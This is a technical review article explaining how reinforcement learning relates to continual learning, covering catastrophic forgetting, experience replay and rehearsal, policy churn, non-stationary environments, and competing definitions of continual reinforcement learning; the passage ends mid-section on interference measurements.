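# Reinforcement learning as a continual-learning problem, and the tools the two fields share

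## Reinforcement learning and continual learning in common terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Continual learning is the study of how a model can keep learning from data that change over time without losing what it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning grew out of optimal control and the psychology of animal learning, while continual learning grew largely out of psychologists' finding, around 1990, that neural networks can forget what they have learned when trained on something new. The fields overlap because a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own training data, and those data shift as its behaviour improves. Even an agent learning a single game therefore faces some of the problems that continual learning studies, and the usual methods for stabilising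 its training closely resemble continual-learning methods.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The reward is a number and can be negative. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) illustrates this loop with a survival game in which the agent moves one cell at a time through a field of food, obstacles and roaming enemies. The agent observes its situation as 145 input bits, chooses among four moves, and receives a positive reward for eating and a negative one for dying.

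The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; here it is a neural network. A good policy maximises the discounted sum of all future rewards, not the next reward alone:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Lin fixed it at 0.9, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about a third of an immediate one. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of this sum when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The correct values of both functions change when the policy changes, even if the environment stays the same.

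An agent could estimate $V$ by playing to the end of the game and adding up the rewards, but temporal-difference learning does not wait that long. It compares two successive predictions and moves the earlier one towards the later:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha \left[ r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small learning rate, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the agent values its current state at 2, receives a reward of 1, and moves to a state it values at 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$ and the error is 3.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 2 to 2.35.

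The target contains $V(s_{t+1})$, which is also one of the learner's estimates and may be wrong. Training towards such a target is called bootstrapping. If the values are stored in a table, the update changes only one entry. A neural network has no separate entries, and Lin noted that an update for one input state affects the network's output for many or all of the others. Correcting $V(s_t)$ can therefore change $V(s_{t+1})$, and so the target.

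The last distinction is whether an agent can learn from data gathered by a different policy, including its own earlier ones. Suppose that in some state the agent used to choose a terrible action $b$ and now chooses a very good action $a$. If it trains $V$ on its old memories of $b$, the value of the state falls, even though the agent no longer chooses $b$. A method that estimates $V$ for the current policy in this way is on-policy, because it needs data gathered by that policy. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is off-policy, meaning it can learn from other policies' data. It keeps a separate value for each action, so a bad experience with $b$ lowers only the value of $b$. Its target, $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$, uses the value of the best next action regardless of which action the agent took next. Watkins proved that Q-learning with a table of values finds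 the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not extend to neural networks, and Lin's Q-learning agent did badly when it trained on old actions indiscriminately.

### What gradient descent needs from its data

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The goal is to minimise the average loss over a distribution of examples $D$, $L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(w, x)]$, where $w$ is the weights. The gradient over all the data would take too much computation, so each step computes the gradient on a small batch and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. When the examples are i.i.d. (drawn independently from the same fixed distribution), the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, and the errors of single batches tend to cancel over many steps.

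When the stream delivers one kind of data for a long stretch and then another, each batch gradient is a fair estimate only of the gradient of the loss on the data currently arriving. The update has no term for the loss on the other data.

A model with two weights is enough to show how training on new data can damage earlier learning. The model predicts $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and both weights start at zero. Example A has input $(1,1)$ and target 2, and example B has input $(1,0)$ and target 3. Training on A alone takes the weights to $(1,1)$, which fits A perfectly. Training next on B alone moves only $w_1$, to 3, and the model now outputs 4 on example A. The weights $(3,-1)$ fit both examples exactly, and gradient descent finds them if the examples alternate, so the error on A comes from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity.

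In real networks the effect can be drastic. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a network that they trained on 17 sums involving the number one and then on 17 involving the number two. After a single pass through the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. It even got worse at $2+1$ and $1+2$, which were in both sets. Enlarging the hidden layer, changing the learning rate and freezing some weights all failed to solve the problem. In a companion experiment on word lists, however, the network easily learned both lists when it was trained on them together. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, attributes it to the same assumption, made by most learning algorithms, that the data distribution is static. When the distribution shifts, new data erase current knowledge.

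### Continual learning

*Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco et al., 2019) gives a definition general enough to cover both fields. The data come from a sequence of distributions $D_1, D_2, \dots$. At step $i$, the algorithm takes its current model $h_{i-1}$, a new training set $Tr_i$, a memory $M_{i-1}$ and possibly a task label $t_i$, and returns an updated model $h_i$ and memory $M_i$.

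The memory must be much smaller than all the data seen so far. Otherwise, a learner could store everything and retrain from scratch, which would remove the problem that continual learning studies.

A reinforcement-learning agent fits the scheme fairly easily. The model is its policy or value network, the training set is its latest experience, the reward is the feedback, and any store of old experience is the memory. The task label is harder to match. Most continual-learning experiments give the learner a sequence of distinct tasks separated by boundaries. But the definition also allows a single task whose data distribution changes over time; the survey's example is a classifier that learns cats and dogs from white animals first and black ones later. An agent learning one game belongs in this category because its experience changes without any task boundary.

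Backward transfer measures forgetting. It is the average of $R_{i,j} - R_{j,j}$ over all pairs with $i > j$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the performance on task $j$ after training on task $i$. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value, which is uncommon, means that later tasks improved performance on earlier ones.

It would be easy to avoid forgetting by never changing the weights, and the learner would then learn nothing new. So every method has to trade stability, the ability to keep what the model learned, against plasticity, the ability to go on learning. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, knew the same problem as the "sensitivity–stability" dilemma. The remedies fall into three broad families, which Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, set side by side:

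- Rehearsal methods mix old examples, which they have stored or can regenerate with a second model, into the new training data.
- Regularisation methods add a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does.
- Separate-parameter methods give different tasks different weights, either by adding new ones or by freezing some of the old.

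### The claim that reinforcement learning borrows

In their robotics survey, Lesort and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can often be framed as continual learning (CL), and that it "borrows several tools used in CL models". They name two ways to make the data look more nearly i.i.d.: running several actors in parallel, and keeping a replay buffer, which they call equivalent to rehearsal. They also write that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method for training policies, constrains its learning with the Fisher information matrix in the same way as EWC. That matrix measures how strongly a network's output distribution responds to small changes in its weights.

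Their reason for the framing, that an agent never has all its data at once, is weak on its own. A stream of i.i.d. examples is never available all at once either, and gradient descent handles it well. Bagus and colleagues argue more convincingly that the distribution of the agent's data depends on its policy, so the data changes as the policy learns. They reserve the term "continual reinforcement learning" for settings where something else also changes, such as the environment or the goal.

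"Borrows" is a claim about history, and dates can test it.

### Who had which idea first

Reinforcement learning had hardly anything to borrow from continual learning for parallel actors. Their counterpart in continual learning is joint training, in which the model sees the data of all tasks together. This is ordinary training, and continual-learning researchers compare their own methods against it. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the best-known parallel-actor algorithm in 2016. It came from a need within reinforcement learning to replace the replay buffer, which on-policy methods cannot easily use.

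Replay appeared in continual learning before it appeared in reinforcement learning. Roger Ratcliff tested a simple form of rehearsal in 1990, retraining a network on a few recent items along with each new one. Lin published experience replay a year later in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991). But Lin's fuller 1992 paper cites neither Ratcliff nor McCloskey and Cohen, and Lin does not justify replay there as a way to prevent forgetting. Lin argues instead that using experiences only once is wasteful, because some are rare or costly, and that repeating them spreads credit for a reward more quickly back to the actions that led to it. Lin does mention interference, but as a danger of replaying too many bad actions.

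Soon afterwards, Lin's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), added a second use for replay, which was to refresh what the agent had learned before. Lin describes an agent that explores one part of its world for so long that its network loses what it knew about another, and calls this the "re-learning problem". This is catastrophic forgetting within a single task, though Lin cites no one for it.

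Robins (1993), *Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a conference paper on rehearsal, appeared later that year. Anthony Robins's longer 1995 paper, now the usual reference for the term, replicates Ratcliff's experiments and builds on them. Rehearsal therefore developed from Ratcliff's work through Robins's, while replay started with Lin. The two look like separate inventions, made within about a year of each other by people working on different problems.

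The two lines of work did connect later. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Reinforcement-Learning Environments* (Cahill, 2010), a master's thesis from Robins's university, Otago, cites Lin's work as one of the few successful combinations of reinforcement learning with neural networks. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues made replay famous with the deep Q-network, which learned Atari games from the screen. They cited Lin's thesis alongside a 1995 theory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly that the hippocampus replays memories so that the cortex can learn new things interleaved with old ones. Catastrophic interference was a large part of the motivation for that theory, so some of the continual-learning rationale for replay did reach reinforcement learning through neuroscience, more than twenty years after the method appeared.

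Reinforcement learning used the Fisher matrix before EWC did. Sham Kakade used it to set the direction of policy updates in 2001, adapting Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient. In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues built on Kakade's work with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which uses the matrix to limit how far one update may move the policy. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues released EWC in December 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017, so reinforcement learning cannot have taken its constraint from EWC. PPO appeared after EWC, in July 2017, but it is a poor example for the survey because Schulman and colleagues designed it to limit policy updates as TRPO does, without computing the Fisher matrix.

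There is also little sign that EWC borrowed from policy-gradient methods. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived its penalty from a Bayesian argument, using an approximation they credit to David MacKay, and no step requires a policy gradient. The two lines of work are not entirely separate, because Razvan Pascanu, who co-wrote the EWC paper, had earlier written about natural gradients with Yoshua Bengio. Still, a common origin in statistics explains the similarity better than borrowing does.

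If anything, the clearer borrowings were terms that continual learning took from reinforcement learning. Lesort and colleagues credit the term "continual learning" to Mark Ring, whose 1994 thesis is titled *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*. By 2018, Tyler Hayes and colleagues had used Lin's phrase "experience replay" in the title of a paper on image classifiers that learn from a stream, for what Robins would have called rehearsal.

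## Where the changing data come from

Parallel actors, replay and limits on policy updates all address the problem that the data used to train a reinforcement-learning agent keep changing. The change has several causes, and a method that removes one can leave the others in place. Some causes operate even in a fixed environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each next state and reward. Others arise because the environment changes, as city traffic does between morning and night.

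### Change in a fixed environment

An agent's successive states resemble each other. If an agent in a game takes 200 steps to cross a room and the network trains on batches of 32 consecutive steps, about 85% of the batches come from a single room, and their gradients carry no information about any other. This happens even with a fixed policy, which visits every room in steady long-run proportions but stays in each one for many steps at a time. The mixing time is the number of steps an agent needs before its visits settle near those proportions. In a large environment, it can be so long that even a long stretch of recent experience overrepresents some rooms. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) treats the growth of mixing time in larger environments as a central difficulty for continual reinforcement learning.

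The long-run proportions also move, because they depend on the policy. Take a game of five rooms in a row. Every attempt starts in room one, the agent passes each room with probability $p$, and a failure anywhere ends the attempt. The agent sees room one in every attempt, room two in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and room five in a fraction $p^4$. Room five's share of all room visits is therefore

$$\frac{p^4}{1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4}$$

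| Chance of passing each room | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 26% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 21% | 20% | 19% | 18% |

At $p = 0.5$, a network that trains on its latest experience gets sixteen examples of room one for every example of room five. At $p = 0.95$, the numbers of examples from the two rooms are nearly balanced. The rows of the table differ only in the agent's skill, not in the rules of the game.

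The top row shows that the agent reaches new regions as it improves. At $p = 0.1$ it reaches room five once in 10,000 attempts, so the network has almost no data about that room. If room five has new enemies and a new layout, adding its data to training is much like adding a new task.

The targets also change as the agent improves. If the only reward is 1 for leaving room five, and there is no discounting, the correct value of room one is the chance of passing all five rooms, $p^5$, which is 0.03 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.77 at $p = 0.95$. The input is the same picture of the room in both cases, but the correct output is 25 times larger because the agent plays better.

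Bootstrapping changes the targets even when the policy is fixed. Suppose $p$ stays at 0.95, every value estimate starts at zero, and each round updates all five rooms at once, setting each room's estimate to 0.95 times the current estimate for the next room. The first round changes only room five, whose value becomes 0.95, and the second changes room four. Room one's target stays at zero until the fifth round, when it jumps to 0.77. With a table of values this only delays learning, but in a network each correction can also shift the estimates for other rooms.

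*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists these changes in the state distribution, the true values and the bootstrapped targets as the main kinds of non-stationarity in a fixed environment. Liu, White and colleagues gave a similar list in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020). They also included the correlation between successive observations. They called the list conventional wisdom that was hard to verify because researchers had no effective way to measure interference in reinforcement learning.

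### How fast the policy moves

An agent's policy can change quickly even though each update moves the weights only a little. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in agents of the deep Q-network type playing Atari games, a single gradient update changed the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, in roughly 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that a change that large would take 1,000 updates.

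Most of this churn probably doesn't improve the agent's play. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions after the agent had stopped improving.

Schaul and colleagues then tested whether the changing data caused the churn. They trained agents normally for 50 million frames, then fixed the data distribution and kept training. The churn stayed high, even when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the agent's actual returns. It dropped sharply only when they froze enough of the network to leave a linear model. So the churn comes mainly from the deep network and its noisy updates, and the changing policy then changes the data.

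An agent can even depend on this instability. In many games, the agent learned well without deliberate random actions, apparently because its constantly changing policy tried enough different actions. When the researchers also made it act with a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, its performance often collapsed.

A moving objective is not a sign of trouble in itself, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) argues. Ordinary gradient descent on a fixed function $f$ also amounts to solving a new small problem at every step:

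$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \theta^\top \nabla f(\theta_t) + \frac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2 \right\} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

The objective in braces changes at each step, but this does no harm because every step helps optimise the same $f$. Q-learning has an update rule but no fixed $f$, which makes it harder to analyse. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the objective changes separately from how much harm the change does.

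### Environments that change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) contains the most widely used classification of changing environments. In its most general problem, every component may change over time: the states, the actions, the reward function, the transition rule that gives the next state, the rule that turns a state into what the agent observes, and the set of possible observations. The scope of the non-stationarity is the set of components that change. Most research covers changes only in the rewards, the transition rule or both. Khetarpal and colleagues knew of no method that handles change in every component.

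The driver of the non-stationarity describes what part the agent plays in causing the change. There are four possibilities:

- **Stationary.** The tasks vary, but they come from a fixed distribution that the agent cannot influence. A robot arm that must grasp a random object from the same bin each time is an example, and so is most multi-task training.
- **Passive.** The environment changes regardless of what the agent does. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi agent that meets different traffic and demand at morning rush hour, lunchtime and evening rush hour. Most experiments in continual reinforcement learning have a passive driver.
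- **Active.** The agent's own behaviour changes the environment, as when an agent generates its own goals or practice opponents.
- **Hybrid.** Both kinds of change occur. Other agents that are also learning may respond to this agent's behaviour, but they change for their own reasons too.

In health apps, the data can change both because of the agent and for outside reasons. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that decide when to send health prompts to a person's phone. Badly chosen prompts can lead the person to delete the app, a change the agent caused. Over a few years, phones, sensors and habits also change independently of the agent.

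If the environment could change in any way at any moment, past experience would be no guide to the future and learning would be impossible. Researchers therefore usually limit the change by assuming either that the environment changes no faster than some maximum rate, as when taxi demand drifts through the afternoon, or that it stays fixed for a while and then changes abruptly, as when a bridge closes overnight.

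The map does not cover the five-room game. The states, actions, rewards and transition rule are all constant, so the scope is empty, and the state-visitation distribution, which does change, is not on the list of components. Khetarpal and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning data are correlated and do not come from a fixed distribution, but they classify only changes in the environment. In a changing environment, an agent's data shift both because the environment changes and because the agent learns. The taxi agent's data, for example, shift because rush hour ends and because it has learned to wait at the station.

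Whether an environment is fixed or changing also depends on what the agent can observe. To a taxi agent without a clock, the environment seems to change, because the same street corner yields many passengers at some times and few at others. If the time is added to the state, so that the full state is $\hat{s} = [s, t]$, the rules become constant. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any environment whose rewards and transitions change with time is equivalent to a fixed environment that the agent observes only in part. This equivalence does not make the problem easier, because the agent may need its entire history to infer the hidden part.

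### From moving data to fixed data

How much of the change reaches the network depends on which data the learning method can use. On-policy methods are affected most, because they train only on data gathered by the current policy. In the five-room game, their training data change from one row of the table to the next as the agent improves.

Off-policy methods can also train on older data, which makes the training data change more slowly. Suppose a store of experience holds equal numbers of room visits from the agent's periods at $p = 0.5$, $0.8$ and $0.95$. Visits to room five make up about 11% of the store, compared with 18% of the data the current policy would gather. The mixture changes slowly, but it doesn't match the data from any policy the agent has followed.

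In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of experience that other policies gathered beforehand. Training can draw its inputs i.i.d., as in ordinary supervised learning. But the targets still change, because the method bootstraps and the policy it evaluates keeps changing.

Holding the data fixed also removes a source of correction. Schaul and colleagues describe earlier work in which Georg Ostrovski and others copied a high-performing agent, froze the original's policy, and kept training the copy on data the original generated. The copy became unstable, and in some cases its performance collapsed, even though the data came from an expert and never changed. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is part of the explanation. Each update uses only 32 transitions but changes the chosen action in a sizeable fraction of states. An agent that gathers its own data tries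 these new actions and learns from the bad ones, which the copy could not do.

Practical systems may move back and forth along this scale. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent learns online during a deployment, researchers analyse the stored data offline, and the revised agent starts a new deployment.

### How this differs from supervised continual learning

A single game has no task boundaries. The agent gets a signal when an attempt ends, but the next attempt restarts the same game. Nothing marks when room five becomes a regular part of the data. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, call task boundaries privileged information because they show when to consolidate what has been learned. A method that relies on boundaries needs a substitute for them in a single game.

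An agent's mistakes change the data it learns from, whereas a classifier in a supervised experiment would see the same images even if it got every answer wrong. Sometimes this helps the agent. Suppose an agent must go through five rooms in order and passes each with probability 0.95. If it forgets room one and its chance there falls to 0.5, room one's share of visits rises from 22% to 35%, so the agent gets more practice where it needs it. But it reaches room five in 43% of attempts instead of 81%, so its later skills get less practice. The change in data can also do lasting harm. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent that explores poorly gathers poor evidence, which limits what it can learn later.

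Old inputs usually come back. In the five-room game, room one returns with every attempt, whereas a supervised experiment often shows the first task's data again only at test time. Khetarpal and colleagues build a general argument on this. An agent that wants to maximise all its future reward should care about past situations in proportion to how often they will recur. The trouble with methods built for separate episodes is that their objective stops when the episode does:

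$$J_{\text{episodic}} = J_{\text{continuing}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=H}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $H$ is the length of the episode, and the sum is all the reward after the episode ends. Leaving that sum out does no harm if every episode comes from the same distribution. But a taxi agent that trains this way during the morning rush optimises for the morning alone, and may lose its evening skills by the time it needs them. By the same reasoning, some forgetting is acceptable. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent must stay good at everything it once learned, and compare the agent to a person who played tennis as a child and has not practised since.

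Finally, the right output for the same input may change. A photograph of a cat usually keeps its label throughout a supervised experiment, so any loss of accuracy on it is forgetting. But the correct value of room one rose from 0.03 to 0.77, and a network that preserved 0.03 would be wrong. Forgetting is harder to measure when correct values change, because a stored test set goes out of date. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each policy against the value of the best possible policy, which stays the same in a fixed environment. Computing this score requires a simulator and a great many trial runs.

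### What counts as continual reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about which problems count as continual reinforcement learning. Mark Ring's 1994 thesis described an open-ended process in which an agent builds complicated behaviour on top of skills it already has. Ring later proposed a more formal version, in which an agent must perform as well as it can in an environment that may change over time or be arbitrarily complex. Khetarpal and colleagues emphasised environments with time-dependent parts, while Abel emphasised the agent.

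In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. They contrast this with Go, where an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning.

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" makes "never stop learning" exact by starting with a set of behaviours that an agent can switch between, called the basis $\Lambda_B$. If the agent uses a particular neural network, the basis might be every possible setting of its weights. Learning is then a search through the basis. An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one fixed member of the basis for ever. Let $\Lambda^*$ be the agents in an available set $\Lambda$ that perform best in the environment. The problem is continual if no agent in $\Lambda^*$ reaches the basis.

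Abel and colleagues use the example of a grid world with ten layouts. At each step there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the walls and rewards switch to a different layout, and the agent is not told which layout is active. They compared Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.1 to Q-learning with a learning rate that shrank to zero. The constant rate did better over 250 runs, which they call unsurprising, since an agent that settles on one policy is soon in a layout that the policy doesn't suit.

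Under the definition, a classifier that sees cats first and dogs later faces a continual problem only if no single member of the basis does best throughout. If one network of the permitted size can handle both animals at once, the problem is not continual, even though this kind of sequence causes catastrophic forgetting.

The definition also depends on the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that almost every continual problem becomes non-continual under a different choice of basis. In the grid world, suppose the basis consists of networks with a memory of recent events. A network with fixed weights might then infer from recent rewards which layout is active, and keep adapting its behaviour indefinitely.

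They reply that any definition of learning needs a reference point, and that in practice the choice is not arbitrary, because memory and computing power limit the networks anyone can build. This is a good answer for an engineer who has a particular network to work with. But it means that "continual" describes a relation between an environment and an agent, so the same game can be continual for a small network and not for a large one. A similar disagreement arises over language models, which can pick up information within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, refuses to count this as continual learning. He says that "all learning is continual" and that the adjective should be unnecessary.

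Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think the problem is more fundamental than the definition. They list four habits of the field that hinder continual learning: modelling the world as a Markov decision process (a fixed environment whose state contains everything relevant to what happens next), searching for an optimal policy, scoring agents by expected total reward, and testing them in games that restart. Each habit supports the others. For example, a game that restarts has a clear best policy, which encourages people to look for one and then stop training. Bowling and Elelimy conclude that environments of interest should have no fixed best policy.

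Their replacement for the usual score is hindsight rationality. At each moment $t$ in the agent's life, take the history $h_t$ that has actually happened and ask how much more reward the agent would expect from there if it modified its policy in some systematic way $\phi$:

$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \phi, h_t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid h_t\big]\Big)$$

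Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward over a long window starting at $t$. The simplest modification replaces the agent's behavior with one fixed policy. An agent is rational in hindsight if this regret shrinks to zero for every modification considered. For fixed-policy modifications, this means that no fixed policy would have earned more reward, on average, in the situations the agent met.

Although nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy, Bowling and Elelimy argue that an agent that acts with enough randomness can estimate it by giving more weight to outcomes that followed actions the other policy would have favoured. They concede that this measure of regret cannot rank two agents, because each one meets different situations. An agent whose mistakes have left it in a dead end can have very little regret about how it behaves there. This is a serious drawback for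 a field that compares methods by their scores, and they accept that leaderboards may still need total reward.

Meinert and colleagues set the most demanding test conditions. In their target setting, the agent receives no task labels or boundaries, nobody resets the world, and learning continues throughout. Learning an Atari game does not meet these conditions, if only because each new attempt resets the game and erases the consequences of the last. The researchers add nine further properties, such as long-term memory and planning at several time scales, and know of no published evaluation in which one agent has shown all ten. They present the list as aims, though, and do not claim that an agent must have every property to count as a continual learner.

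### The big world hypothesis

Bowling and Elelimy call for environments without a fixed best policy. Khurram Javed and Sutton argue that the real world is such an environment for an agent of realistic size. Their big world hypothesis, set out in a 2024 paper, is that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. In announcing a talk by Javed, Amii (2023), an AI institute, described a difference in size of several orders of magnitude, which puts the best policy and the exact value function beyond what the agent can represent. The agent must use an approximation instead. The most useful approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in now, so it needs to change when the agent moves on.

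This explains why the basis should be too small, which Abel's definition does not. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) presents the same idea as a small agent in a big world. The agent cannot store everything about the world, so it has to forget some things to make room for others.

According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers won't make the problem go away, partly because more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to learn. Sutton adds in the Sequoia interview that the world contains many other agents, so no single agent can match its complexity.

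*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who argue that different AI models converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. On that view, an agent with enough varied training in simulation could act in the real world without further learning. Agents with fixed policies have sometimes succeeded. Gazi and colleagues cite one that learned the racing game Gran Turismo in simulation and then beat champion human drivers with its policy fixed. They attribute this partly to an accurate simulator and a game whose rules hardly change. Javed and Sutton claim only that the world is too big for the agent in many problems, so success in a small enough game does not refute them.

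Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, tried to prove the hypothesis. They argue that the usual way to create a big world, capping the agent's memory or computing power, is arbitrary and gives up the benefits of scale. They instead make the agent part of the environment, like a pattern of cells inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The environment then has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes.

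Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is always limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second result depends largely on their choice of goal. They reward the agent for "interactivity", which their experiments measure as how much continued learning improves its predictions over those of a copy that has stopped. An agent that stops learning therefore gains nothing by construction. The experiments are more informative. The agent keeps seeking out experience that it can learn to predict, so it creates its own non-stationarity, and the usual non-linear deep networks struggled to keep this up. Deep linear networks did better as they grew.

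### The objection from the fixed best policy

A fixed environment has a fixed best policy. If it has finitely many states and actions, a standard theorem guarantees that some policy is at least as good as every other in every state. Learning a single game therefore seems not to be a continual-learning problem at all, and it seems a mistake to explain it with ideas from that field.

A fixed best policy does not prevent catastrophic forgetting, because forgetting happens during training, when gradient descent has to learn from whatever data arrive. In the five-room game, the best policy never changed, but room five's share of the data rose from 3% to 18%, and the correct value of room one under the current policy rose from 0.03 to 0.77. By Abel's definition, a game is still not a continual problem for a network that can represent the best policy and settle on it. Bagus and colleagues also reserve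 the term "continual reinforcement learning" for cases in which something besides the policy changes.

In 2007, Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that, even in a problem that never changes, an algorithm that keeps adjusting to its current circumstances can outperform any algorithm that converges. To see why, suppose the agent now cycles through the five rooms, spending 200 steps in each, and receives a reward of 1 per step in room five and 0 elsewhere. A predictor with a single adjustable number has to guess the reward at each step. The best constant guess is 0.2, with an average squared error of 0.16. If the predictor instead moves its guess a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives, the guess is far off for a few steps after the agent enters room five and again after it returns to room one, but nearly right the rest of the time.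 Its average squared error is about 0.01.

The tracking predictor does better because it is too simple to represent the whole game and because neighbouring steps are alike. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar tracking rule as one of its basic examples of a continual-learning agent. If a richer predictor received the current room as input, the advantage would disappear, since one fixed rule would then predict every reward.

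Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage for tracking in a larger problem, computer Go. Abel and colleagues used Go to illustrate learning that can stop. Both descriptions of Go are reasonable, because a program that could store the best move for every position would have nothing left to learn, while any program that can't may gain by adjusting to the current game.

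## Forgetting and lost plasticity inside a single task

An agent can suffer catastrophic forgetting even when the best policy is fixed, but only experiments can show whether agents do forget within one game. Scores alone are not enough, because an agent whose score stops rising may be forgetting, or it may have explored too little, trained too briefly or run out of network capacity. Since 2020, researchers have separated these explanations and found two kinds of failure: interference, in which learning about one part of the game damages what the network has learned about another, and loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

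### The Memento experiment

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves between rooms collecting keys and avoiding hazards, and rewards are rare. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network, on this game with an added reward to encourage exploration. The agent quickly reached 6,600 points and then stopped improving, even with longer training or a larger network. Its replay buffer already held experience from beyond that point, so exploration wasn't the obstacle.

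The researchers then copied the agent's network and started every episode of the copy's training from the position where the original had got stuck, an experiment they named Memento. This way, the copy trained only on what came next, and its updates could not damage the original network's play in the opening. The copy reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum of 14,500 points. An agent with fresh random weights also got past the plateau from the same position, so progress did not depend on what the first agent had learned.

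To repeat this across the whole Atari suite, Fedus and colleagues chose the starting positions automatically. They sampled a play-through from the trained agent's buffer and used the earliest point where the score reached its maximum. The second Rainbow agent improved on the first in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. For the plain deep Q-network, the median gain was 17%. Training a single Rainbow agent for twice as long gave only 3.3%, and doubling the network's capacity gave 7.4%, though an appendix puts the median gain from the larger network at zero. The second agent needed 5 million frames to match what the single agent gained from 200 million extra frames.

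Besides reducing interference, Memento gives the agent more practice at the frontier, because the agent starts there and spends all its time there. In the five-room game, an agent that passes each room half the time makes only 3% of its visits to room five, so doubling its training would still leave it with far less practice there than an agent that starts in room five. Some of the 25% gain may come from this concentrated practice. When the second agent started from a varied set of high-scoring positions instead, the median gain fell to 11.9%, although more games improved. Fedus and colleagues think the varied starts required more generalisation but avoided the problem of always starting from a position the agent couldn't escape.

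### Prediction errors in other parts of the game

A more direct test measures how an update on one part of a game changes predictions for the rest. The deep Q-network is trained on targets computed by an older copy of itself, called the target network. The targets stay fixed until that copy is refreshed, so training in between is ordinary supervised regression, and any increase in error on other parts of the game must come from changes to the network being trained.

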